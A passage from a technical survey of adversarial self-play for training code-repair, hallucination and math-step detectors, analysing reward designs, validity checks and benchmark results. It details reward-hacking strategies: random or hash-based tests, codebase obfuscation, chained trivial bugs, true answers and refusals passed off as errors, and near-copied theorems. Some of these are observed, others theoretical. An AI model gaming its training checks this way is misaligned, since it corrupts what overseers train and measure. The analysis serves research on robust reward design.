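Self-play SWE-RL (Wei et al.) runs seven "consistency checks" before the detector sees a bug. Each check blocks a way the inserter could earn its reward without supplying a proper repair task.

| Check | What has to hold | Cheat it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list covers every file that the weakening patch touches | Inventing tests that no repair can satisfy, or leaving weakened tests in place during scoring |
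| Test parser | The parser turns the raw output into a pass or failure for each test | Results too garbled to show whether anything broke |
| Test script | On the original code, the script yields a minimum number of passing tests | Claiming credit for failures that were already there, or picking a nearly empty set of tests |
| Bug scope | The patch changes a minimum number of files | Tiny edits in a single place |
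| Bug validity | A minimum number of tests that passed before now fail | Empty changes and harmless rewording |
| Test weakening | Some of the failing tests pass once the weakening patch is in place | An irrelevant weakening patch, which would leave the detector without a useful description of the bug |
| Inverse mutation testing | Restoring any one changed file makes at least one failing test pass | Padding the patch with files that have nothing to do with the bug |

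Inverse mutation testing is named after mutation testing, an older technique in which a developer judges a set of tests by making random changes to a program and checking whether the tests fail. The inverse version takes the tests as given and checks whether each change matters.

Suppose a bug must change at least three files, and the inserter changes the jacket shop's tax file, its rounding file and the file that prints its banner. The tax change breaks one test, the rounding change breaks another, and the banner change only renames a variable. The check records the two failing tests, then restores one file at a time while leaving the other two changed. Restoring the tax file makes the tax test pass, and restoring the rounding file makes the rounding test pass. Restoring the banner file fixes neither test, so the check rejects the bug. Without this check, the inserter could meet the three-file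 minimum with one real change and two meaningless ones.

The check works file by file, so it doesn't catch padding within a file that also contains a real change. It can also reject a valid bug. If two files each break the same test and no other, restoring either one alone leaves the test failing, so the check counts neither file as contributing.

Another possible gap is that the inserter writes the test script and parser. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before scoring, but they use the inserter's script and parser to run the tests and read the results. None of the seven checks requires repeated runs to agree, so a bug that fails its tests only some of the time could cause trouble.

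### How an inserter could stop the learning

In chess or Go, more self-play generally makes both players better. Wei and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold when one player sets tasks for the other, because a sufficiently capable inserter can get the highest possible reward while the detector learns nothing useful. They describe several strategies for doing this, all of them theoretical rather than observed in their training runs.

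The simplest loophole requires permission to write tests. The inserter writes a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26 percent of the time. The inserter then earns an average reward of 0.37 per bug indefinitely, while the detector averages about −0.49 whatever it does. This would be hard to spot from the results, because the detector gets a mixture of successes and failures, which is normally the sign of a bug worth learning from. But the successes don't depend on the quality of the repairs, so the updates are pure noise.

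A developer might respond by requiring a test to give the same result whenever it runs on the same code. The inserter can get around this by writing a test that computes a number from the text of the code and uses it to decide whether the repair passes. The same repair then always gets the same result, but different repairs pass or fail effectively at random. Requiring the original code to pass doesn't help, because the inserter can write the test so that it always passes that exact text. Adding a harmless comment to the original code and running the test again would probably expose this trick, since the text would no longer match.

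An inserter that can't change the tests can instead make a function return the wrong answer at random, then rewrite the whole codebase so obscurely that the detector can't find the change. The detector's best response is then to do nothing. Wei and colleagues note that the inserter's strategy isn't technically dominant, because the detector could still lower the inserter's reward by damaging the code further, though it has no reason to. They consider the strategy hard to rule out in theory as long as the inserter can write arbitrary programs. In practice, an inserter without information about how its training works might never find it.

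Inverse mutation testing should block the rewriting step, but it may not if the tests fail at random. A file rewritten to be obscure but behave exactly like the original breaks no tests, so restoring the original should fix none, and the check should reject the bug. With random failures, a test may happen to pass when the check restores an irrelevant file, which then counts as part of the bug.

This kind of randomness can enter training without any elaborate scheme. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and predict their output. Normally, a program entered the training data only if it ran and printed the same thing twice. When they removed this filter, the model began producing programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on a random setting that changes from run to run. Accuracy fell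 from about 14 percent before training to below 1 percent under all four combinations of rewards they tried. With the filter, it rose to between 67 and 71 percent.

The model in that experiment wrote new programs rather than breaking correct ones, and removing the filter also let in programs that crashed. Still, the ambiguous programs were probably an important cause. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every program has exactly one output. There, removing the filter left accuracy near its starting level, provided that the solver's reward was based on the true output and not on agreement among its own answers.

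An inserter with fewer powers can still control difficulty through one narrow feature and ignore everything else the detector should learn, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision. Their arithmetic example is long multiplication, where the inserter can add digits until the problem is hard enough. In software, it can hide one type of bug under increasingly obscure code, or chain several moderate bugs so the detector must fix them all.

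By chaining small bugs in one task, the inserter can keep pace with an improving detector. Suppose the detector fixes a certain kind of small bug 70 percent of the time, and each repair succeeds or fails independently. If a task contains four such bugs, the detector fixes all of them 24 percent of the time, which is close to the inserter's target. If the detector improves to 90 percent per bug, the inserter needs thirteen bugs to bring that rate to 25 percent. The tasks get longer and the inserter's reward stays near its maximum, but the detector practises only one kind of repair.

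Because of these strategies, Wei and colleagues don't want the players to explore the game to its end. They recommend drawing the inserter's material from a large and varied body of real code or documents, keeping the inserter close to the behaviour its instructions describe, and stopping before it develops tunnel vision. They also advise against expecting self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the training stays tied to human language.

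Wei and colleagues say they adopted some of these measures but don't list which. The real repositories clearly provide varied material. The training tasks also contain no model-written issue descriptions, partly because the ones the model wrote in early attempts were incoherent and all followed the same patterns. It's less clear whether the researchers limited the depth of self-play on purpose. The training runs were short, but Wei and colleagues also report an instability that produced gibberish and kept them from scaling up the training.

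### How much the catch rate matters in practice

Wei and colleagues compared three ways of instructing the inserter. When told only to introduce bugs, the inserter made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on them produced the weakest detector. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, because the detector then had to rebuild the missing parts. Alternating between this instruction and one to undo past improvements recorded in the project's history worked best.

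If the detector fixed one-line bugs every time, the inserter would have received a reward of −0.8 for each, which should have discouraged it from writing them. It took a different prompt to get rid of them, which suggests that the reward had little influence over the kind of bug the inserter wrote.

Another experiment suggests the same thing. Wei and colleagues removed the catch rate from the inserter's reward, giving +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't. The resulting detector was almost as good as the one trained with the full reward, whose advantage they call slight and largely negligible.

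Their explanation is that the catch rate is a weak and noisy signal. The inserter receives a single number for a long piece of work, with no indication of which part made the bug hard. The number also depends heavily on chance. In eight repair attempts, a bug with the ideal catch rate of 26 percent has about a one-in-four chance of being fixed exactly once, which earns 0.775, and about a one-in-eleven chance of never being fixed, which earns −0.8. The average rewards for bugs with catch rates of 20 and 40 percent differ by only 0.09, while the standard deviation between sets of eight attempts is 0.55 for the 20 percent bug and 0.33 for the 40 percent bug.

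Results are similar for Absolute Zero, the 2025 self-play system from which Wei and colleagues adapted their reward. Its model sets itself programming problems and earns more for those it often gets wrong, as long as it sometimes gets them right. *CompassPlay* (2026) compared this difficulty reward with training only the solver. The difficulty reward raised average accuracy on programming from 55.0 to 56.9 percent but lowered accuracy on mathematics from 48.0 to 47.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the solver-only figures come from a single run. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and final accuracy fell by 2 percent.

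The catch rate may also be a poor guide because, according to *CompassPlay*, two equally hard problems can differ in how much a model learns from them. *CompassPlay* rewards a problem if training on it would change the solver in roughly the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. This reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 points on mathematics.

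So most of the improvement in Self-play SWE-RL probably comes from the validity checks, the prompts and the constant supply of new bugs from a changing model. In the notation of the previous section, the simplified reward sets $M = C > N$, so the inserter has no reason to evade the detector. It still has a reason to choose safe errors, which in the jacket problem were the blatant ones. Blatant errors may be less of a problem in repair. Deleting a large block of code reliably breaks tests and is easy to see, but rebuilding the block can still be hard.

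Wei and colleagues never tried paying the inserter more for bugs that the detector fixes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order of the payments matters. The lack of observed cheating is also less reassuring because an inserter that barely responds to the catch rate is unlikely to discover a trick for controlling it. A more capable model or a longer training run might respond more strongly.

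### When valid bugs stop resembling real ones

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* deals with the problem that a bug can pass every check and have the right difficulty but still be unrealistic. Choi and colleagues let the inserter make any edit to a short Python program, as long as the result still runs and fails at least one test. The detector then makes four repair attempts. The inserter's reward is +1 if one, two or three attempts succeed, −0.2 if none or all do, and −1 if the bug is invalid.

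With a true catch rate of $q$, the average reward for a valid bug is

$$R(q) = 1 - 1.2\left[q^4 + (1-q)^4\right],$$

which peaks at a catch rate of 50 percent, with a reward of 0.85. Unlike the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, this one pays the same for a bug that the detector fixes once as for one that it fixes three times. It keeps the inserter away from both extremes, and the bugs get harder in absolute terms only because the detector improves.

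To find out whether the detector was learning anything of general use, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench. It takes programming tasks from an existing collection and pairs each task with four different buggy programs:

- a correct solution into which a human annotator has put one to four small mistakes;
- a failed solution by a language model, which an annotator has then edited without making it correct;
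- a failed solution by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly weak programming model;
- a failed solution by gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model.

The two unedited models introduced their bugs by accident while attempting the task. Since the instructions and tests are the same for all four programs, any difference in the fix rate comes from the bug itself. In one task, the program must chart how much of the variation in some data a single component explains. The edited program plots the wrong quantity, while the programs from both unedited models sum the numbers along the wrong axis.

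During ordinary self-play, the fix rate on these realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, with the largest drop on human-written bugs, even though the inserter's bugs were still getting harder and the detector was still getting better at fixing them. Choi and colleagues call this distribution drift. The tests only establish that a program is broken, so nothing keeps the inserter from drifting towards odd edits that no programmer would make. The result resembles tunnel vision, although the inserter seems to drift into it without exploiting any particular trick.

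The drift doesn't depend on one model playing both roles. Choi and colleagues also trained the inserter and the detector as separate models, and the average fix rate after ordinary self-play was no better.

### Anchoring the inserter to real bugs

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the training of both players. It uses a pool of 900 reference bugs, with equal numbers from each of the four sources, all from tasks outside the test set.

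The inserter gets a small bonus for bugs that resemble the reference bugs. For each valid bug, an embedding model converts the difference between the correct and broken code into a list of numbers, giving similar edits similar numbers. The program then averages the edit's similarity to the five closest reference edits, subtracts a running average of recent scores, limits the result to a fixed range, multiplies it by 0.2, and adds it to the inserter's reward.

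Subtracting the running average matters because invalid bugs don't receive the similarity term. Without the subtraction, every valid bug would get a bonus just for being valid, and training would push less towards realism.

Even a bonus this small counts in full when the other rewards in a group are equal. So if all four bugs are valid and suitably difficult, the inserter learns only about realism from that group.

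On some tasks, the program also replaces the inserter's bug with a reference bug and updates only the detector. Updating the inserter on these tasks as well lowered the final average from 36.1 to 33.6 percent. The inserter hadn't written the reference bugs, so the results on those tasks gave little information about its choices.

The table gives the percentage of bugs each detector fixed in a single attempt, on 127 tasks it hadn't seen in training. The "detector only" column is for a detector trained on the same reference bugs mixed with bugs from an inserter that never changes.

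| Source of the bug | Before training | Detector only | Ordinary self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited model code | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Even ordinary self-play scored higher on human bugs than the untrained model, at 63.7 percent compared with 58.3 percent. The decline Choi and colleagues describe is from an earlier peak. They chose which version of each model to test by its score on separate validation tasks, so the test results may not show ordinary self-play at its worst. When they started from a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, ordinary self-play ended slightly below the starting point on human bugs, at 50.8 percent compared with 51.6 percent.

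Anchoring helped most with mistakes made by language models. On purely human bugs, its advantage over ordinary self-play was 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks. The size of the overall advantage is also a little uncertain, because Choi and colleagues report an average of 29.1 percent for ordinary self-play in their main results but 20.9 percent with shared weights in their comparison of shared and separate models. They don't explain the difference.

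The two parts of the remedy work much better together. Mixing in reference bugs raised the average for ordinary self-play by only 0.4 points and the similarity bonus raised it by 1.8, but using both raised it by 7.0. Choi and colleagues suggest that the bonus steers the inserter towards realistic bugs, while the mixing keeps the detector exposed to them as the inserter changes. Restricting the inserter to a fixed set of small code changes instead left the average at about 23 percent, below the untrained model's.

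A similarity reward can create its own loophole. In a second experiment, on mathematical proofs, *CompassPlay* showed the problem-setting model a theorem and rewarded it for new theorems whose proofs would train the solver in the same direction. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the theorems eligible for this reward were near-copies of the original, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The inserter in Anchored Self-Play has less opportunity to copy, because its prompt contains the correct program and no reference bugs. It could still learn to repeat a few high-scoring edits, and the bonus doesn't reward variety.

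The choice of reference bugs also determines which bugs the detector gets better at fixing. With a pool of only human bugs, it fixed 67.5 percent of human bugs, the best result for that kind, but less than 12 percent of either kind of unedited model mistake. The main results therefore come from a favourable test, because the reference pool and the benchmark share the same four sources. On DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, the anchored detector fixed 60.3 percent, compared with 58.7 percent after ordinary self-play and 55.0 percent before training. Its advantage over ordinary self-play was 1.6 points there, down from 7.0 in the main test, but rose to 7.6 when Choi and colleagues trained on part of DebugBench and tested on the rest.

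## Hallucination Self-Play: paid for evading, the inserter stops inserting errors

Ordinary English sentences don't come with tests that can show an error is real, as code can. *Hallucination Self-Play*, from researchers at Simon Fraser University, Microsoft and the University of Illinois at Chicago, trains a detector to catch false or unsupported claims in ordinary English. When the researchers rewarded the inserter only for getting past the detector, it stopped inserting errors and wrote true answers, as expected from the four-option example.

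In this system, a hallucination is a claim that a given document contradicts or doesn't support. Even a true statement counts as a hallucination if nothing in the document supports it.

### How the game runs

Both players start as copies of the same small language model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset that also provides Wikipedia passages and short reference answers. The inserter reads a question and its passages, and is supposed to write a complete answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. It writes this answer from scratch instead of altering a correct one, and its prompt doesn't specify what kind of error to make.

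The detector reads the same material plus the answer, and lists the phrases it considers hallucinated. An empty list means it passes the answer. It earns 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, whichever phrases it picked. The researchers would have preferred to reward it for picking the right phrases, but a small inserter can't reliably mark its own errors. The detector can therefore earn full reward for flagging a hallucinated answer even if it lists the wrong phrases.

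The players take turns training. During the inserter's turn, the program runs the frozen detector ten times on each answer and computes $s$, the share of runs that flag it. The inserter's basic reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0, \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Like the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, this reward is highest on average at an intermediate catch rate, here about 23 percent. During the detector's turn, the frozen inserter supplies the hallucinations, and the program keeps only those that earned a positive reward.

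The program mixes these with an equal share of sound answers, which the original model writes under instructions to stick to the passages. The researchers filter the sound answers against the reference answers. They don't use the reference answers as sound examples because those are usually very short and look nothing like a model's normal output. If they had, the detector could have relied on length alone, passing every short answer and flagging every long one.

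### True answers that count as missed errors

The program assumes that whatever the inserter writes is a hallucination, so it records a miss whenever the detector passes an answer.

The French chemist Claude-Auguste Lamy and an English chemist discovered thallium independently, and one of the prompts in *Hallucination Self-Play* is a question about the year the English chemist died. He was William Crookes, who died in 1919. If the inserter answers "1919", the detector is right not to flag the answer, but the program counts this as a successful evasion.

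This does more damage than inserting blatant errors, which would at least teach the detector correct verdicts. Here the true answer enters the training data labeled "hallucinated", and the detector gets no reward for judging it correctly.

### Two gates, and the answers that got around them

To stop the inserter from leaving out errors, the researchers added two validity tests, which they call reward gates. An answer that passes either gate counts as a real hallucination and receives the basic reward.

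The first gate checks whether the inserter's text contains the correct answer. If the reference answer is "1919" and the text doesn't contain it, the text passes. The original model also checks for abbreviations and aliases, which an exact text search would miss.

The second gate passes an answer if it mentions a person, place, date or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages, because such an answer seems to contain an unsupported fact. A standard named-entity recognition program identifies the entities.

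With both gates in place, the inserter began refusing to answer or writing trivial, meaningless replies. A refusal passes the first gate because it doesn't contain the correct answer, and it gives the detector nothing to flag because it makes no false claim. The researchers describe this second hack as unexpected, although it follows from the first gate, which counts any reply without the correct answer as wrong.

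To fix this, Hallucination Self-Play gives any trivial answer a reward of −1, regardless of the gates' and the detector's results. A keyword list catches refusals, and the original model checks for evasive answers. Its prompt includes the Crookes question with two sample answers. One, that he was a prominent English chemist of the mid-19th century, is evasive because the question asks for a year. The other, that he died in 1905, is wrong but answers the question.

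The payment for a true answer changed between versions of the paper. The first version multiplies the basic reward by −1 when an answer fails both gates, and the revised version of October 2026 multiplies it by 0. Under the revised rule, a true answer and a real hallucination that the detector always catches both earn 0. This is the same kind of tie as in Chen and colleagues' payments, although the inserter still has a reason to avoid refusals.

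### Trying the gates on five answers

Suppose the passages say that Crookes lived from 17 June 1832 to 4 April 1919 and that he and Lamy discovered thallium independently. The table shows the results of the checks on five possible answers, assuming each check works as intended.

| Answer | What it is | Correct answer missing? | New entity? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in 1905. | Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Eligible for reward, rightly |
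| He died in 1919. | True | No | No | No reward, rightly |
| I can't answer that question. | Refusal | Yes | No | −1, rightly |
| He died in 1919, at the age of 86. | True | No | Yes, the age | Eligible for reward, wrongly |
| Crookes, who died in 1919, learned of thallium from Lamy. | Hallucination | No | No | No reward, wrongly |

The fourth answer is true, and a reader can work out the age from the two dates. But the number 86 does not appear in the passages, so if the entity program picks it out, the answer passes the second gate. If the detector then raises a false alarm in one of its ten runs, the inserter gets a reward of 0.9, and the answer is added to the training data labeled as a hallucination. Training on enough of these answers would teach the detector to flag correct arithmetic.

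The fifth answer contradicts the passages, but it gives the right year and uses only names already in them. It fails both gates, so the inserter gets no reward for a valid error. Hallucinations that state a false relationship between familiar names may be among the harder ones to spot, and these gates discourage the inserter from writing them unless it also gets the final answer wrong or adds a new name.

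The same sentence could even turn up among the sound answers, because the filter there relies on the reference answer, which this sentence contains. If the original model made this mistake while trying to be accurate, the detector would lose reward for catching it. The researchers acknowledge that some of their sound answers contain hallucinations, but say the noise left after filtering is acceptable.

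The checks can also go wrong, because the original model performs two of them. If the inserter writes the year as "nineteen nineteen" and the alias check doesn't recognise it, a true answer passes as a hallucination, and the inserter has an incentive to write more years that way. If the check sees an alias where there is none, the inserter only loses a reward it should have received. Training therefore tends to reinforce answers that exploit the first kind of mistake. The original model doesn't change during the game, so the players can't make its checks more lenient, but the inserter can learn where they are already lenient.

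Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this kind of reward hacking in self-play where language models judge answers without a reference answer. The same pattern appeared without training when a program selected from several attempts at programming and competition mathematics problems. The check for evasive answers also lacks a reference answer, since it sees only the question and the inserter's reply. The alias check is probably safer because its prompt includes the reference answer.

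### What happened without the gates

The researchers tested the safeguards by removing them, using a smaller inserter with 4 billion parameters and 500 questions held out of training. For each version, they counted the answers with a positive reward, which the program would keep for training the detector. They also read ten answers from each version by hand to see how many were real hallucinations.

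| Version | Real hallucinations | Average reward | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90% | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| No gates | 0% | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 70% | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
| Neither | 0% | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

Without the gates, every answer earned a positive reward, and none of the ten that the researchers read was a hallucination. This version had the highest reward and the most data, but it was useless for training. Without the gates, the penalty for trivial answers made no visible difference, presumably because the inserter had no need to refuse when a true answer already earned the full reward.

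With samples of only ten answers, the drop from 90 to 70 percent real hallucinations could easily be chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap heavily (roughly 60 to 98 percent for nine out of ten, and about 40 to 89 percent for seven out of ten). The interval for zero out of ten ends at about 28 percent, well below the range for the full system, so the evidence that the gates work is much stronger than the evidence that the penalty does.

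The penalty may also more than halve the number of real hallucinations produced. If the researchers drew their ten answers from the usable ones, the full system produced about 82 real hallucinations and 9 mislabelled answers, compared with about 194 and 83 without the penalty. Whether the cleaner data is worth losing that many good examples depends on how much mislabelled data the detector can tolerate, which the researchers didn't test in this comparison.

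The average reward covers only usable answers, so 0.288 means the detector flagged those answers in about 71 percent of its runs. That is far above the 23 percent at which the basic reward peaks. Most of the hallucinations the full system kept were therefore fairly easy to catch, at least when this smaller inserter wrote them.

The gates affect the detector by changing what the inserter learns to write and by deciding which answers enter the detector's training data. Pu and colleagues separate these two effects in their programming experiments and conclude that the filter on the data matters more for stability than the reward does. The comparison in *Hallucination Self-Play* doesn't separate them. A useful test would be to train the inserter without gates while the program still discards true answers before the detector sees them, though if the inserter writes only true answers, there might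 be hardly any data left.

### A reward of 1.000 that the formula can't pay

The published average reward of 1.000 is impossible under the published formula, even if the average covers only answers with a positive reward. With ten runs, the highest reward an answer can get is 0.9, when exactly one run flags it. An answer that no run flags gets 0.

The formula would also have made the hack look different. A true answer that the detector never flags earns nothing under it, so the inserter would profit only from false alarms. If each run has a false-alarm chance of $f$, a true answer earns on average

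$$(1 - f) - (1 - f)^{10}.$$

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a true answer earns 0.35 on average. At 23 percent it earns 0.70, the most that a real hallucination can earn on average. Under the printed formula, then, the inserter should have learned to write true answers that look slightly suspicious. Some of them would have gone unflagged in all ten runs and earned 0, so it is very unlikely that all 500 would have been usable.

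The reported figures do fit a simpler rule that pays $1 - s$ in every case, even when no run flags the answer. Each true answer that the detector leaves alone then earns exactly 1. The first version of the paper describes a penalty for answers that fail both gates, which also suggests the simpler rule. Multiplying by −1 gives an unflagged true answer a full penalty under that rule but leaves its reward at 0 under the printed formula.

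The formula and the table can't both describe the same experiment. The researchers may have used the simpler rule only for this comparison, or for the main training as well, and the released code should show which. In the full system, the simpler rule would give the highest possible reward to a true answer that gets through the gates unflagged, and also to a hallucination that no detector could recognise from the passages. With the exception at zero, neither would earn any reward.

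### Did the detector improve?

The main test was RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people have marked the hallucinations. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter detector that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The last column, the F1 score, combines the first two figures and is high only when both are high.

| Training so far | Hallucinated texts flagged | Flags that were right | F1 |
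|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of its own successful reasoning | 59.1% | 79.6% | 67.4 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on human labels | 63.1% | 79.6% | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9% | 77.1% | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8% | 77.5% | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4% | 77.2% | 74.3 |

The detector's final score is about the same as the 74.5 that GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, gets when it also reasons before answering. The detector improved mainly by flagging more hallucinations, and the share of its flags that were correct fell slightly.

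The self-play used only question answering, but most of the gain came on descriptions of data. Compared with reinforcement learning on human labels, three rounds of self-play raised the F1 score from 69.7 to 71.1 on question answering and from 72.2 to 81.4 on descriptions of data. The researchers interpret this as reasoning skills carrying over to other tasks. Another possibility is that the detector's threshold for flagging descriptions of data had been too high, since it caught only 61.1 percent of the hallucinated ones before self-play, and that training on an even mix of sound and hallucinated answers lowered it.

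Detectors that don't write out their reasoning did better overall. After training on human labels, one based on the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.9, and one round of self-play raised this to 80.5. A detector based on a different, 8-billion-parameter model went from 77.3 to 78.4.

To see whether the inserter has to keep learning, the researchers compared it with a fixed one on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets for checking claims against documents. The detector started at 82.5. Training against the fixed inserter raised its score to 83.3 in the first round but lowered it to 73.6 in the second. With an inserter that trained between rounds, the detector scored 83.8 and then 84.4.

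After one round, the trained inserter's advantage is only half a point, so most of the evidence for it comes from the second round. The researchers give the usual explanation, that a fixed inserter's errors become too easy. That would explain a score stuck near 83, but not a fall of almost ten points. The fall looks more like what Chen and colleagues saw when their detector trained against an inserter that was too weak, which they attributed to overfitting, though it could also be the result of one bad run.

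A fixed set of good examples can still produce a strong detector. Si, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter detector on synthetic examples filtered for quality and diversity, and rewarded it for good explanations as well as correct verdicts. It scored 86.4 on LLM-AggreFact, two points above the best self-play result. The two detectors differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to filtering alone.

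## Sneaky generators and critics in mathematical reasoning: proving that a planted step is wrong

A reference answer shows whether a mathematical solution ends correctly, but not which step went wrong. This is a problem in games where the inserter alters a single step, because many different steps can lead to the right answer. Three systems from 2025 test planted errors in different ways. Chen and colleagues let another model finish the problem, Juneja and colleagues compare the altered step with the original, and Zou, Wei and colleagues, in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, have the inserter write a whole solution, then check only its final answer.

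### Letting a solver finish the problem

Chen and colleagues presented SPC (Self-Play Critic) at NeurIPS 2025. Its inserter, the sneaky generator, receives a problem and a correct partial solution. It picks one of five error types, such as a calculation error or a misread condition, and rewrites the last step to contain that error. The detector, the critic, reads the problem and the solution up to that point, analyses the last step and gives a verdict on it. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

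Both players start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers first train each player for its role on examples from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset with human labels on about 800,000 solution steps. The self-play that follows needs no further human labels.

For the validity check, the model that wrote the original solution completes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as a valid error only if at least 75 percent of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. Chen and colleagues preferred this to asking a language model whether the step is wrong, because language model judges are biased.

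In the jacket problem, the line that computes tax on 40 dollars instead of 30 passes the check if every completion that continues from it ends at 34 dollars.

### Two lines that the check gets wrong

Suppose the inserter instead writes "We first find 10 percent of 40 dollars, which is 4 dollars." This is true, but it could lead the solver to add 4 dollars of tax. If every completion ends at 34, the check marks a true line as an error. A detector that correctly accepts the line gets −1, and the inserter gets +1.

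The inserter even has an incentive to look for such lines, because derailing the solver with true statements becomes more attractive as the detector gets better at recognising false ones. In *Seirênes* (2026), an adversary model learned to write misleading hints, some of which completely derailed a 4-billion-parameter solver and also fooled Gemini-3-Flash. Those hints don't have to be true, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to derail solvers, but not that it can do so using only true statements.

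Requiring every completion to fail makes the trick harder. If the solver still reaches the right answer 20 percent of the time after a misleading line, the line passes by luck 41 percent of the time with four completions, 17 percent with eight and 3 percent with sixteen. The paper doesn't give the number of completions.

The check can also reject a real error. After reading that the tax is 10 percent of 40 dollars, the solver may write "Wait, the tax applies to the reduced price" and go on to 33. One such completion is enough for the check to reject the line. The inserter then gets −1 and the detector loses a good example. This does less damage than certifying a true line as an error, because no wrong label enters the detector's data. But it teaches the inserter to avoid mistakes that solvers tend to repair, so the detector gets little practice on them.

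Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured both kinds of mistake in a simpler labelling method, which counts a step as correct if at least one completion from it reaches the right answer. These labels agreed with human labels on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on the model. A detector trained on them gave a score of 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime, but only 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3.

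SPC's labels are probably better than that, because of the 75 percent requirement. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the simpler method mostly flagged errors too early on problems that the completing model rarely solves. With a strong mathematical model, it mostly overlooked errors on problems that the model usually solves, because the model repaired them. Requiring the solver to do well from the original step should therefore prevent many wrong labels, but it should also discard more real errors.

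The protection is incomplete. About 90 percent of SPC's training data comes from problems the solver got right in only one or two of four attempts. Ding and colleagues would class the solver's confidence on these problems as low or medium, levels at which they found more labelling mistakes.

Xie and colleagues reduce the other mistake by asking a language model whether a successful completion explicitly corrected the step. If it did, they don't count its success as evidence that the step was right. This raised agreement with human labels to between 67 and 71 percent. In SPC, the same method could prevent some real errors from being rejected, but it would bring back the language-model judge that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid. A check like this will probably become more necessary, since *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* trains solvers specifically to recover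 from corrupted reasoning.

### No reward for a caught error

SPC pays the inserter −1 both for an invalid change and for a valid error that the detector catches. Suppose an attempt produces a valid error with probability $v$, and the detector catches valid errors at rate $q$. The attempt earns +1 with probability $v(1-q)$ and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is

$$2v(1-q) - 1.$$

When the detector catches everything, $v$ drops out because of the tie between caught errors and invalid changes.

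With one of the solvers, 21.5 percent of the initial inserter's changes passed the validity check, and 20.6 percent of those got past the initial detector, so only about 4 percent of attempts earned +1. By the end of training, the two rates were 33.6 and 30.3 percent, so about 10 percent of attempts succeeded.

The researchers trained the inserter on 6,000 examples per round, with 2,000 successes (missed errors) and 2,000 of each kind of failure (caught errors and invalid changes). Without this balancing, failures would have far outnumbered successes, and about four-fifths of the failures would have been invalid changes.

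The equal mix doesn't break the tie between caught errors and invalid changes. The average reward in the mix is −1/3, so missed errors get an advantage of +4/3 and the other two both get −2/3. The mix may even favour invalid changes. They are about 4.6 times as common as caught errors among the raw attempts, so any one caught error is 4.6 times as likely as any one invalid change to enter the training set and be penalised. After accounting for this sampling, the effective reward is about +10 for a missed error, −1.3 for a caught one and −0.3 for an invalid change.

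With these effective rewards, a valid error is worth more than an invalid change only while the detector catches it less than 91 percent of the time. The initial detector caught 79 percent, so valid errors were still worth more at that point. The 91 percent threshold is a rough estimate because the success rates are for one solver and the training used three.

Counting invalid changes as failures still matters a lot. When Chen and colleagues left them out and trained the inserter only on valid errors, the share of its changes that passed the check fell from 21.5 percent to 12.1 percent. The errors were no harder to spot either, with 19.6 percent of them fooling the initial detector. Training only for evasion probably pushed the inserter towards smaller changes, many of which made no difference to the solution.

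### What the detector learned

The researchers mix in sound steps to discourage the detector from flagging everything. They also choose its training samples so that half are correct verdicts and half are incorrect. They collect four verdicts on each planted error, which often yields both a correct and an incorrect verdict on the same step. Training on these pairs raised the first-round score on ProcessBench to 76.8 percent, compared with 75.0 percent without pairing.

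The table shows results on three sets of human-labelled steps, each with equal numbers of sound and wrong steps. DeltaBench contains longer solutions from reasoning models.

| Measure | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRM800K, sound steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps flagged | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
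| DeltaBench, average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench, sound steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps flagged | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

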